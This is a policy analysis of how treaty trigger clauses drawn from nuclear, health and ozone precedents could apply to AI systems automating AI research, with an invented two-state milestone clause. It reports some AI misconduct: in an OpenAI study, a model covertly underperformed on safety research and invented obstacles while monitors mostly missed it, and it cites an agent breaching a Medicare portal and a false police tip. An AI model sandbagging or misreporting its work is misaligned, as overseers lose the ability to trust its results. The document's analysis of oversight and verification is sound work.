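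The approach in the Russian case seems better than either extreme. It let the government decide the sensitive question of what a country's security requires, while the panel decided the factual question. A drafter can copy it by defining the trigger as an observable fact and not applying the word "considers" to that fact.

In all of these precedents, however, a state claimed that a condition *was* met in order to escape a duty. A dormant obligation gives a state the opposite incentive, because it can avoid its duty by denying that the condition is met or by saying nothing. A court can test an explicit claim for good faith, but a government that never reports a radioactive leak has made no claim to test. A treaty could partly remedy this by requiring a state to give written reasons, on request, for concluding that its duty has not been triggered, as the convention between France and Djibouti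 suggests.

### A ruling can come years too late

Even an excellent court may rule too slowly to help in an emergency. The table gives the number of months from the first formal step to the ruling in each case.

| Case | First step | Ruling | Full months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua v. United States | April 1984 | June 1986 | 26 |
| Djibouti v. France | January 2006 | June 2008 | 28 |
| Ukraine v. Russia | September 2016 | April 2019 | 30 |
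| Qatar v. Saudi Arabia | October 2018 | June 2020 | 20 |
| China v. United States | April 2018 | December 2022 | 56 |

A judgment two years after a reactor accident may lead to compensation and make the next government more careful, but it cannot replace the missing report.

Courts can act faster by issuing interim orders. Thirty-one days after Nicaragua filed its case, the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to stop restricting access to Nicaraguan ports. That would be quick enough for a duty that continues for months, such as admitting inspectors or keeping a factory closed, but too slow for a duty to give a warning.

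Who reviews a decision is therefore a separate question from what happens in the meantime. A treaty can require the state to comply first and dispute the decision later. This is sensible when a false alarm does little harm, as with an accident report. But wrongly halting an industry for two years could be ruinous, so governments will want some check before that duty takes effect.

### Between the state and the court

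A technical body can decide quickly whether a trigger has been met, without depending on the interested state. The 2015 nuclear deal, for example, used the IAEA to decide when Iran's sanctions relief could begin. This works when experts can measure the condition and have access to the evidence. It works less well for a phrase like "significant non-performance", which requires political judgement as well as measurement.

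A named official can judge whether more open-ended conditions have been met. The WHO's Director-General, for example, can act faster than any court, but an official whose decision triggers a demanding obligation will face strong pressure.

Drafters can also write a treaty so that the trigger is presumed met unless doubters prove otherwise or gather the votes to block the obligation, as with chemical weapons challenge inspections. Because a weak accusation may then be enough to activate the obligation, this approach suits duties that the accused can perform without lasting harm.

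The United States proposed a different compromise in December 2024. Each government would have judged its own security claims without review by a panel, but a country that lost trade because of a security measure could have sought compensation without alleging a breach, and then withdrawn some trade benefits of its own. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog asked whether the present administration still supports the idea, which the March 2026 proposal did not mention in its section on security. The idea would be harder to apply outside trade, because raising a tariff does not undo harm such as a neighbouring country's exposure to radiation.

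A treaty could combine these devices. An official or technical body could decide within days, the duty could start at once, and a court could later correct mistakes and award compensation. None of the treaties in the earlier sections does all of this. Most have no judicial review of the trigger, and the power to overturn the first decision, where it exists, usually belongs to a council of governments.

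| Trigger | Decider | Kind of review |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident that could affect another state | State where the accident happens | Afresh, by arbitrators or the International Court, but only after a year and not for parties that opted out |
| Request for help after a nuclear accident | State that wants help | None |
| Disease outbreak that a state must report | State where it occurs | No compulsory court review, though WHO can seek verification |
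| International health emergency or pandemic emergency | WHO Director-General | None |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | Complaining participant in the 2015 deal | Political: the Security Council can vote to keep the relief |
| Stricter limits on listed ozone-depleting substances | The parties, at their meeting | Political: the parties can change their own decision |
| Entry into force of a treaty | Depositary, who counts ratifications | Rarely needed |
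| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | State that requests it | Political: 31 of 41 council members can stop it |
| Test-ban inspection, if the treaty enters into force | Council, by 30 of 51 votes | Political: a majority can end it after the first report |
| IAEA special inspection | The agency | Political: its board, if the state objects |
| Armed attack on a NATO ally | The allies, separately or together | None |
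| Consultation under NATO's Article 4 | Any ally | None |
| Withdrawal from the NPT | State that wants to leave | Good faith in principle, though no court has tested it |

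## Whether AI research automation can serve as a treaty trigger

A sceptic can argue that the nuclear and health triggers would not work for AI research automation. The argument rests on five premises about reactor accidents and outbreaks:

1. They have a recognisable onset.
2. Outsiders can detect them.
3. Experts share units and definitions for them.
4. Time to act remains after the trigger.
5. The affected state gains from reporting.

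If AI research automation has none of these features, a treaty that copied those triggers might never activate or activate too late. But the argument also depends on reactor accidents and outbreaks having all five features, and they have several of them only partly. If an existing treaty has worked without one of these features, an AI treaty might too.

### A change without a first day

The Chernobyl reactor exploded at a known time, so a duty to report could have started then. AI research automation has no such moment, because companies hand over tasks to AI systems gradually. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, warned investors on 26 October 2026 that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the company's share prospectus and finds that, a week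 later, the company admitted this had already happened.

Outbreaks often lack a clear start too. Ebola was spreading in 2026 before anyone identified the virus, and the second mpox emergency built up gradually. The ozone layer also thinned over years. States still wrote workable rules for all three by specifying when somebody had to make a decision. Gradual change makes that point more arbitrary, but drafters can still choose one.

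### Measures that disagree

Whether a trigger is met can depend on how automation is measured, as two figures from Anthropic show. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which drew on a securities filing. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude led only 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August. That share had been under 1 per cent in February.

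The code figure leaves out much of what engineers do, since they increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. Anthropic estimated the research figure by having its own models rate the work, according to its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. Humans still supervised the work that Claude led. The ratings depend on where the rater draws the line between leading and helping. If a researcher poses a question and Claude designs, runs and analyses the experiment, a rater could reasonably say either one led. A treaty body would also hesitate to rely on ratings by a company's own models unless it could check a sample against the original work.

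The choice of measure could move the date a treaty takes effect by a year or more. If the trigger were AI writing most of a developer's code, the treaty's duties would already apply to Anthropic, but they would not have applied in August if the trigger were AI leading half of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

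A treaty could instead be triggered by a measured speed-up in research, but the size of the speed-up depends on what is measured. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, points out that research output did not necessarily rise eightfold, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa still calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

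METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what this implies for researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on ideas for using that power better. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. If computing power keeps contributing one unit, doubling the total to four units requires three units from ideas, so ideas must come three times as fast. Cotra estimates that they would need to come two to three times as fast.

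Finding ideas takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, output rises with the square root of labour, so producing ideas two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much because good ideas become harder to find as research advances.

| Measure at Anthropic | Figure | Period |
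|---|---|---|
| Share of code that Claude wrote | Over 90% | September 2026 |
| Share of research and development that Claude led | 26% | August 2026 |
| Code merged per day, compared with 2021 to 2024 | 8 times | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Researchers' speed-up, by staff's informal estimates | About 12 times | Autumn 2026 |
| Pace of improvement in models, compared with a year earlier | About 2 times | October 2026 |

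Even the last figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). A legal threshold of two would fall in the middle of that range, so each side in a dispute could choose a defensible method that gave the answer it wanted.

The available tests are also becoming less useful as models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had reached the test's ceiling fifteen months later. METR found that one Claude model could work on a task for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026)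 concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

The nuclear and health treaties do not depend on precise definitions either, and officials often disagree when they apply the health regulations' Annex 2. But experts in those fields can still use a measured dose or a laboratory test. AI researchers have no agreed quantity to use in the same way.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

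Anthropic had to define automated research for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it plans to take as its models improve. According to Zinner, the policy's threshold is met if the company has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought before.

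Under the policy, Anthropic must measure the doubling against both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. For the doubling to count, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, rather than extra staff or computing power. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

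Other companies use different thresholds. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the "critical" level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI researcher or several months of producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Amazon's rule applies to a model that can automate AI research. A developer could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's. Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the recent changes to its policy.

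Anthropic then had to decide whether it had met the new threshold. The August report acknowledged that AI was speeding up the company's research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version shown to METR stated this with less confidence and described a speedup of more than two as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

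METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded on 5 November that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking the models had not. The next day, Cotra judged from the public evidence that the company had crossed it by then.

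On 9 November, Anthropic published its safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 and tentatively concluded that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, Anthropic told US securities regulators that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The two statements are consistent, because one is about a single model and the other is about the expected pace of the company's research. But under a treaty, governments could cite the first to argue for delay or the second to argue for action.

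Allowing Anthropic to act on expectations partly solves the problem of gradual onset. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waits for them will act late. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, what acceleration it expects from them, or by what date.

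Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop its research. It plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. A treaty could help because it would bind Anthropic's competitors too.

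### What outsiders can see

Sweden learned of the Chernobyl accident from its own instruments, but governments have no similar way to detect AI research automation at a foreign company. The company sees a milestone first because it has the unreleased models, the internal research records and the staff who know how their work has changed.

According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased internal models are included, which raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside companies.

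METR had much more access than most outsiders can get. At Anthropic's invitation, METR researchers spent about 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to Lorica, they still lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative. As a result, the public could read METR's main conclusions but could not check most of the reasons for them.

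An outside review may also find that a company's evidence is too weak to support its conclusions. In October METR published a separate review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the claim as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. The reviewers' reason for agreeing will become weaker as models become more capable, which is when a milestone would matter most.

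Models can make the evidence misleading. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16 per cent on matched tasks presented as research to make models more capable. Staff had also seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles without admitting it. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and an earlier model showed essentially no gap.

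The result shows that a model can do research tasks badly without reporting it, so an inspector who relied on test scores alone might conclude that a milestone was still some way off after a company had passed it. The result does not show that models are hiding how well they can automate AI development, because the model did worse on safety research but not on the capabilities research that a milestone would probably measure.

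Outside detection also has limits with radiation. In 2017, a cloud of radioactive ruthenium alerted other governments to a release, but they could not prove where it came from. If a foreign company passed an AI milestone and kept quiet, other governments might not even know it had happened.

### How much time remains

Cotra warns that if the current acceleration simply continued, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time. Lorica cautions that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

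Even at the current pace, a treaty body would have to work quickly. If Anthropic really was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made about 22 weeks of progress at its old pace during METR's 11-week assessment. Forecasts may not give much warning. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026.

Reactor accidents and outbreaks can also leave little time to respond, which is why the nuclear convention covers likely releases of radioactive material. Having time helps only if governments use it, and most did not after the COVID-19 declaration. An AI trigger would have to come early, and governments would need to decide beforehand how to respond.

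Unlike a virus, an AI training run can be stopped by an order, and a company can comply soon after receiving one. But the company would still have the capable models it already had.

### Whether developers gain from reporting

News of AI failures can be slow to reach the people affected. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

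In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was treated as spam, so it apparently did little harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police said the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it was unacceptable.

State laws set much shorter limits for the incidents they cover. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But California's deadline runs from discovery, so it does not limit how long a company takes to notice what its model has done. The 24-hour limit in the health regulations has a similar weakness.

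A developer may have more to lose from reporting a milestone than from reporting an incident. Under a treaty that limited automated research, reporting a milestone could force the developer to stop its most valuable work. The details could also help competitors, which is why Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. A government that saw AI as a source of military or economic power might also want the milestone to go unreported.

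Anthropic's conduct is a partial counterexample, since the company gave METR access and announced that it had met its own threshold. A developer that wants its competitors to slow down may benefit from showing how fast the technology is moving. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which requires a company to tell investors about important risks. A government laboratory would have neither reason to report.

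States do not always gain from reporting a nuclear accident or an outbreak either, as South Africa found when it reported the Omicron variant. But a government or company that stays silent about an AI milestone is more likely to go undetected than a state that stays silent about an accident or outbreak.

### Why rules for incidents miss gradual change

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether rules for reporting AI incidents would catch the cases they are meant to catch. Their framework applies eight criteria in sequence:

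1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. No exclusion applies, such as an existing legal exemption for military systems.
3. The incident calls for immediate escalation because AI helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, someone stole a model's weights (the numbers that define it), or the developer lost control.
4. The incident has the same root cause as earlier ones, in which case officials assess them together.
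5. Harm has occurred in a recognised category and reached one of the two highest levels on a five-level scale.
6. Containing the incident requires international coordination.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. A near miss has revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

The framework classifies an incident as "escalate" if it needs an international response, "alert" if countries should share information or offer support, and "discard" if it needs no international response. The team tried the framework on ten cases.

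| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored cyber-espionage using Claude Code | Escalate |
| Mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok | Escalate |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate |
| AI coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot in India, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
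| Reported Israeli use of AI to select military targets | Discard |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
| Seeding of AI training data with Russian propaganda | Escalate |

The framework handled sudden, severe incidents well when AI's role was clear, as in the cyber-espionage case. Harm that built up from many small events was harder to assess. At the peak, people used Grok to make about 6,700 sexual images an hour without the subjects' consent. A single image might have scored only 2 or 3 for severity, so the case escalated only because the fourth criterion let the team assess the images together.

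The psychological harm case exposed a deeper problem with rules based on separate events. OpenAI had disclosed that about 500,000 people using ChatGPT each week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Grouping these interactions allowed the case to escalate, but the harm had no start date and occurred continuously in many countries. Such a rule must then either stay triggered permanently, which makes it useless, or never be triggered. Gomez and colleagues call these ongoing harms "standing conditions".

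In most cases, the EU's AI Act and California's law require a developer to report only after harm has occurred, even if the developer saw the danger earlier, so the false police tip would probably not have to be reported. Neither law has a working method for combining small incidents. Some legal tests are also too vague to apply quickly. California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, are clear but miss moderately serious cases.

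The team proposes a method borrowed from finance. Banks compare fraud losses with a normal level and issue an alert when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. AI developers could similarly report an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. They would first need common categories and continuous data. Without these, each developer would choose its own normal level.

Gomez and colleagues did not test AI research automation against their criteria, but it would probably not meet them. If AI systems came to lead 60 per cent of a company's research without any accident, theft or loss of control, the case would meet none of the criteria for escalation or an alert, so officials would discard it. The team considered making a system's level of autonomy a separate criterion but left it out because they thought it insufficient by itself.

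A trigger that limits how much the measure may change would work better. Claude's share of research rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, which would exceed almost any reasonable limit. But this is only an extension of the team's idea. The original test covered just ten cases, and the team acknowledges that other assessors might have judged some of them differently.

The team's finding about who has early information on incidents applies more directly. For most types of incident, developers have almost all of this information and the least incentive to report it, which the team considers a reason to make reporting mandatory. This also makes the sceptic's points about detection and reporting the hardest to answer, because the developer that would have to limit its research is also the main source of evidence that the limit is required.

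### Proxy indicators, expert panels and scheduled reviews

One reply is to use proxy indicators, which stand in for a capability that is hard to observe. Computing power is one candidate because inspectors can count chips, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would use it to decide which projects to audit. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. A company's pace of research could therefore double without its computing power crossing a threshold. Such a threshold is more useful for deciding which companies to watch than for determining whether they have reached the milestone.

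Other proxies, such as the share of research that AI leads or how researchers spend their time, are closer to the milestone but easier for companies to manipulate. For example, a developer could have an employee formally approve every experiment and then claim that humans led them all. Using several indicators would make manipulation harder. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend choosing measurable proxies before an incident and testing the rules on realistic cases.

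An expert panel could weigh indicators that point in different directions. The WHO Director-General does not need a fixed number of cases to declare an emergency, and most of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic agreed on a speed-up of about a factor of two, although individual methods gave very different results. A panel could also examine secret evidence without publishing it, but it would need a right of access, since METR could see Anthropic's evidence only with the company's consent. The panel's independence would also matter. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but Chan and Huamani note that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

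Scheduled reviews would remove the need for anyone to notice when automation began. The parties to the Montreal Protocol review its limits at least every four years, but Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose more than 26-fold in six months. Reviews of AI would have to be much more frequent and be completed faster. METR's review of the July models appeared 16 weeks after the date it covered, and five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. A quarterly review would be out of date before it was finished unless the reviewers received data continuously.

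## Applying the precedents to an AI milestone clause

Suppose two rival states, A and B, both have leading AI companies and want limits that take effect only if AI systems take over much of the companies' research. The example clause below is invented, but most of its parts come from the treaties in the earlier sections.

> **Example clause**
>
> 1. This clause takes effect when AI systems lead at least half of the research and development at any AI developer in State A or State B.
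> 2. Each state shall notify the other within 24 hours of learning that one of its developers may have reached this level. Each state shall give a joint panel access to its developers' research records at all times.
> 3. The panel has one member from each state and a third whom both states choose. Within 14 days of a notice, or of a request from either state, it shall decide by majority whether a developer has reached the level.
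> 4. If one has, the states shall consult within seven days. Within 30 days, both shall stop all their developers from letting AI systems lead research on more capable models.
> 5. If the panel does not decide in time, the duties in paragraph 4 begin, unless both states agree otherwise.

| Part | In the example | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI leads half of a developer's research | Numerical limits in the Iran nuclear deal |
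| Detection | Notices from states, and a panel with permanent access | Nuclear accident reports and routine inspections |
| Decider | Panel of three | The Iran deal's advisory board, though its opinion was not binding |
| Time limits | 24 hours, 14 days and 30 days | Health notices and snapback |
| Duty | Consult, then stop AI-led research | NATO's Article 4, then the Montreal Protocol's limits |
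| Default outcome | Duties begin unless both states agree otherwise | Snapback |

### The trigger and the evidence for it

The IAEA could weigh Iran's uranium however Iran described it, but a developer's AI-led share depends partly on how the developer organises and labels its work. Anthropic expects its own figures to shift if developers coordinate to slow down, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The panel would therefore have to determine whether a falling share reflected real restraint or a change in how the developer described its work.

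Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss means a better model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

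Inspectors could calculate loss from the model and an agreed set of texts, without asking who led an experiment. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to write code and solve science problems. A company could presumably produce a much better AI researcher while the model's pretraining loss stayed the same. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, values loss as a research tool but warns that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

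Paragraph 2 of the example copies the nuclear convention's notice requirement and its main weakness, which is that the first report must come from the state that would have to stop. The panel's access is meant to make up for this. Anthropic plans a similar arrangement, in which evaluators from several outside organisations would work inside the company with about as much access as its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power.

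Such access creates a secrecy problem between rival states, because a company would strongly object to a panel member from a rival state reading its research records. The states could let only the third member see the raw records. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, and a treaty panel would need at least that right. None of this would reveal a secret government laboratory, because the panel can examine only the developers it knows about.

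### How much changes while the procedure runs

Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in the six months to August 2026. The table starts at 26 per cent and shows what the share would be at the end of each procedure. In the "steady" column, it keeps rising by about 4 percentage points a month. In the "compounding" column, it keeps doubling about every 39 days, the rate needed to grow 26-fold in six months.

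| Procedure | Time | Steady | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health notice, with 48 hours to assess and 24 to notify | 3 days | 26% | 27% |
| Example clause, from first knowledge to the stop | 45 days | 32% | 58% |
| Snapback, with the full dispute process | Up to 65 days | 35% | 83% |
| Ozone adjustment under the standard time limits | At least a year | 76% | 100% |

Neither column is a forecast. The last parts of research are probably the hardest to automate, so the compounding rate is unlikely to continue to 100 per cent.

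Health notices are fast enough on either assumption. Snapback might not be, because the compounding share would pass half after about 37 days, well before the sanctions procedure ended. Even the example clause would be too late if the states wanted AI-led research to stop by the time the share reached half. With a 45-day procedure, they would have to set the trigger at about 44 per cent for steady growth or 22 per cent for compounding growth, without knowing in advance which to choose.

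The ozone timetable is far too slow for AI because of its notice periods and annual meetings among 198 parties. Two states can meet within a week, but they would still need the power to change a limit without ratifying a new treaty, because tests of AI models quickly become too easy to be useful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* offers a model for a clause granting that power. Its limits on training could change after the agreement took effect, and few parties would have to consent.

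### What two indicators can and cannot fix

Suppose the panel checks two indicators, such as AI's share of research and how fast models improve. Each misses 20 per cent of real crossings of the threshold. When there has been no crossing, each gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of checks. Assume for now that their errors are independent.

If the panel requires both indicators to agree, it detects 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of real crossings and misses 36 per cent. It gives a false alarm only when both are wrong, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of checks.

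If the panel accepts either indicator, it misses a crossing only when both indicators miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. But when there has been no crossing, both indicators correctly show none in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of checks, so the other 19 per cent produce false alarms.

Repeated checks make the contrast sharper. Over a year of monthly checks with no crossing, the panel would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if either indicator were enough, and an 11 per cent chance if it needed both. A missed crossing, on the other hand, often becomes only a delay. A panel that needed both indicators would have about a 5 per cent chance of missing the same crossing three months in a row. (These figures assume that one month's errors do not affect the next month's.)

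The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how rare real crossings are. If only one check in twenty follows a real crossing, about 21 per cent of alarms are genuine when either indicator is enough, compared with 77 per cent when the panel needs both.

So either indicator should be enough to trigger duties that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as notifying the other state, consulting it and opening records. A duty to stop research should require both indicators. The example clause wrongly makes a single finding trigger both consultation and the stop.

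Real indicators will probably share some errors. The next table gives the rates of missed crossings and false alarms as the overlap grows.

| Rule | Independent errors | Half of each indicator's errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 36% missed, 1% false | 30% missed, 5% false | 20% missed, 10% false |
| Either is enough | 4% missed, 19% false | 10% missed, 15% false | 20% missed, 10% false |

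If the two indicators share all their errors, the second adds no information. This could happen if both relied on the same company records or on ratings by the same AI model. Concealment would have a similar effect, because a developer that wanted to hide that it had crossed the threshold would try to distort both. The panel should therefore take its indicators from different sources, for example one from research records and another from its own tests.

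### A state, an official or a panel

If each state judged whether its own developers had reached the milestone, the leading state could deny that they had. Letting each state judge the other's developers, as under snapback, would allow the trailing state to stop its rival with a weak accusation. It would be acceptable for one state to be able to force consultations this way, as any NATO ally already can, but not a halt to research.

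A named official could decide faster than a panel, with no risk of a tied vote. But an official who could halt the most valuable research in two rival states would face much more pressure than the WHO Director-General does, and the states might never agree on a successor.

When the two national members of the panel in the example disagree, the third member decides alone, much as a single official would. The national members are still useful because they can examine the evidence and report to their governments, which makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome finding as ignorant or biased.

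Scholefield and colleagues would leave the decision to a network of AI safety institutes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would create an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. If such a council needed both votes to find that a milestone had been reached, either government could block the finding.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

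The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality. Each year they must summarise existing research in a report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. They can also publish briefs on particular topics. The General Assembly gave the panel no right to inspect companies and no power to bring a duty into effect, and it excluded military AI from the panel's work.

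The panel's first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026), cited a benchmark on which AI agents outperformed human researchers at tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often at eight-hour tasks. Because models had improved since those tests, the panel treated the results as a minimum estimate of what AI agents could do. It also found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

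The panel warned that evidence may arrive too late to inform decisions. Figures in its own report dated quickly. It cited a report that developers were using AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code, and two months later the figure at Anthropic was over 90 per cent. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to IPS (2026).

In some ways the panel resembles the three panels that advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol. UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* explains that that panel's members also serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments. The ozone panel does not recommend policy either. About half its members should come from developing countries, and its reports must reflect minority views.

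The ozone and AI panels differ mainly in how their reports are used. The parties to the ozone treaty set the panels' tasks and must base any adjustment on their assessments. The AI panel presents its report at an annual UN dialogue that lasts up to two days, and no binding limits depend on the report. The panel could still help by publishing a brief on how to measure AI research automation, which two rival states could adopt as a common definition.

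The United States would oppose making the panel the decider. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China and Russia in favour and the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, quoted an American representative as saying that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

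### If the panel does not decide

Paragraph 5 of the example copies snapback by requiring the state that wants to avoid the duties to get its rival's consent. Suppose State A is ahead and the third member falls ill. The two national members disagree, 14 days pass, and both states must stop AI-led research. State B has less to lose from the stop, so it has little reason to release State A. State B may even have caused the deadlock by objecting to every proposed replacement for the third member.

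Reversing the default would give State A the same opportunity, since it could then avoid the duties by keeping the panel from deciding. The states can reduce the benefit of a deadlock under either default. They could name substitutes for the third member before ratifying and let one take over automatically. If the panel still did not decide, its silence could start consultations and open the records to the other state's experts, while the stop would require a positive finding. The stop could also lapse after 60 days unless the panel confirmed it, so that one mistake did not halt research indefinitely.

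The 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* also had an automatic cut that only a large majority could prevent. Governments and companies knew the date almost eleven years in advance, but an AI developer might have only weeks to prepare for a stop.

Pachocki's proposal makes stopping the default at an earlier point. A company that reached a common limit would have to wait until it could monitor its models well enough, so it would have a reason to produce evidence quickly instead of withholding it. But it would also have a reason to exaggerate how good its monitoring was.

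### An entry-into-force condition based on computing power

States A and B could agree that the treaty takes effect when both have ratified it. A treaty open to more countries might instead copy the Kyoto Protocol and require ratification by states with a set share of the world's AI computing power. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that in 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent and all other countries had 10 per cent.

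Kyoto's 55 per cent threshold would let the United States bring the treaty into force without China, but not the reverse. At 80 per cent, the United States would need partners but still not China, because all the countries other than China hold 85 per cent between them. The treaty would need China only if the threshold were above 85 per cent. The United States and China could bring it into force by themselves at any threshold up to 90 per cent.

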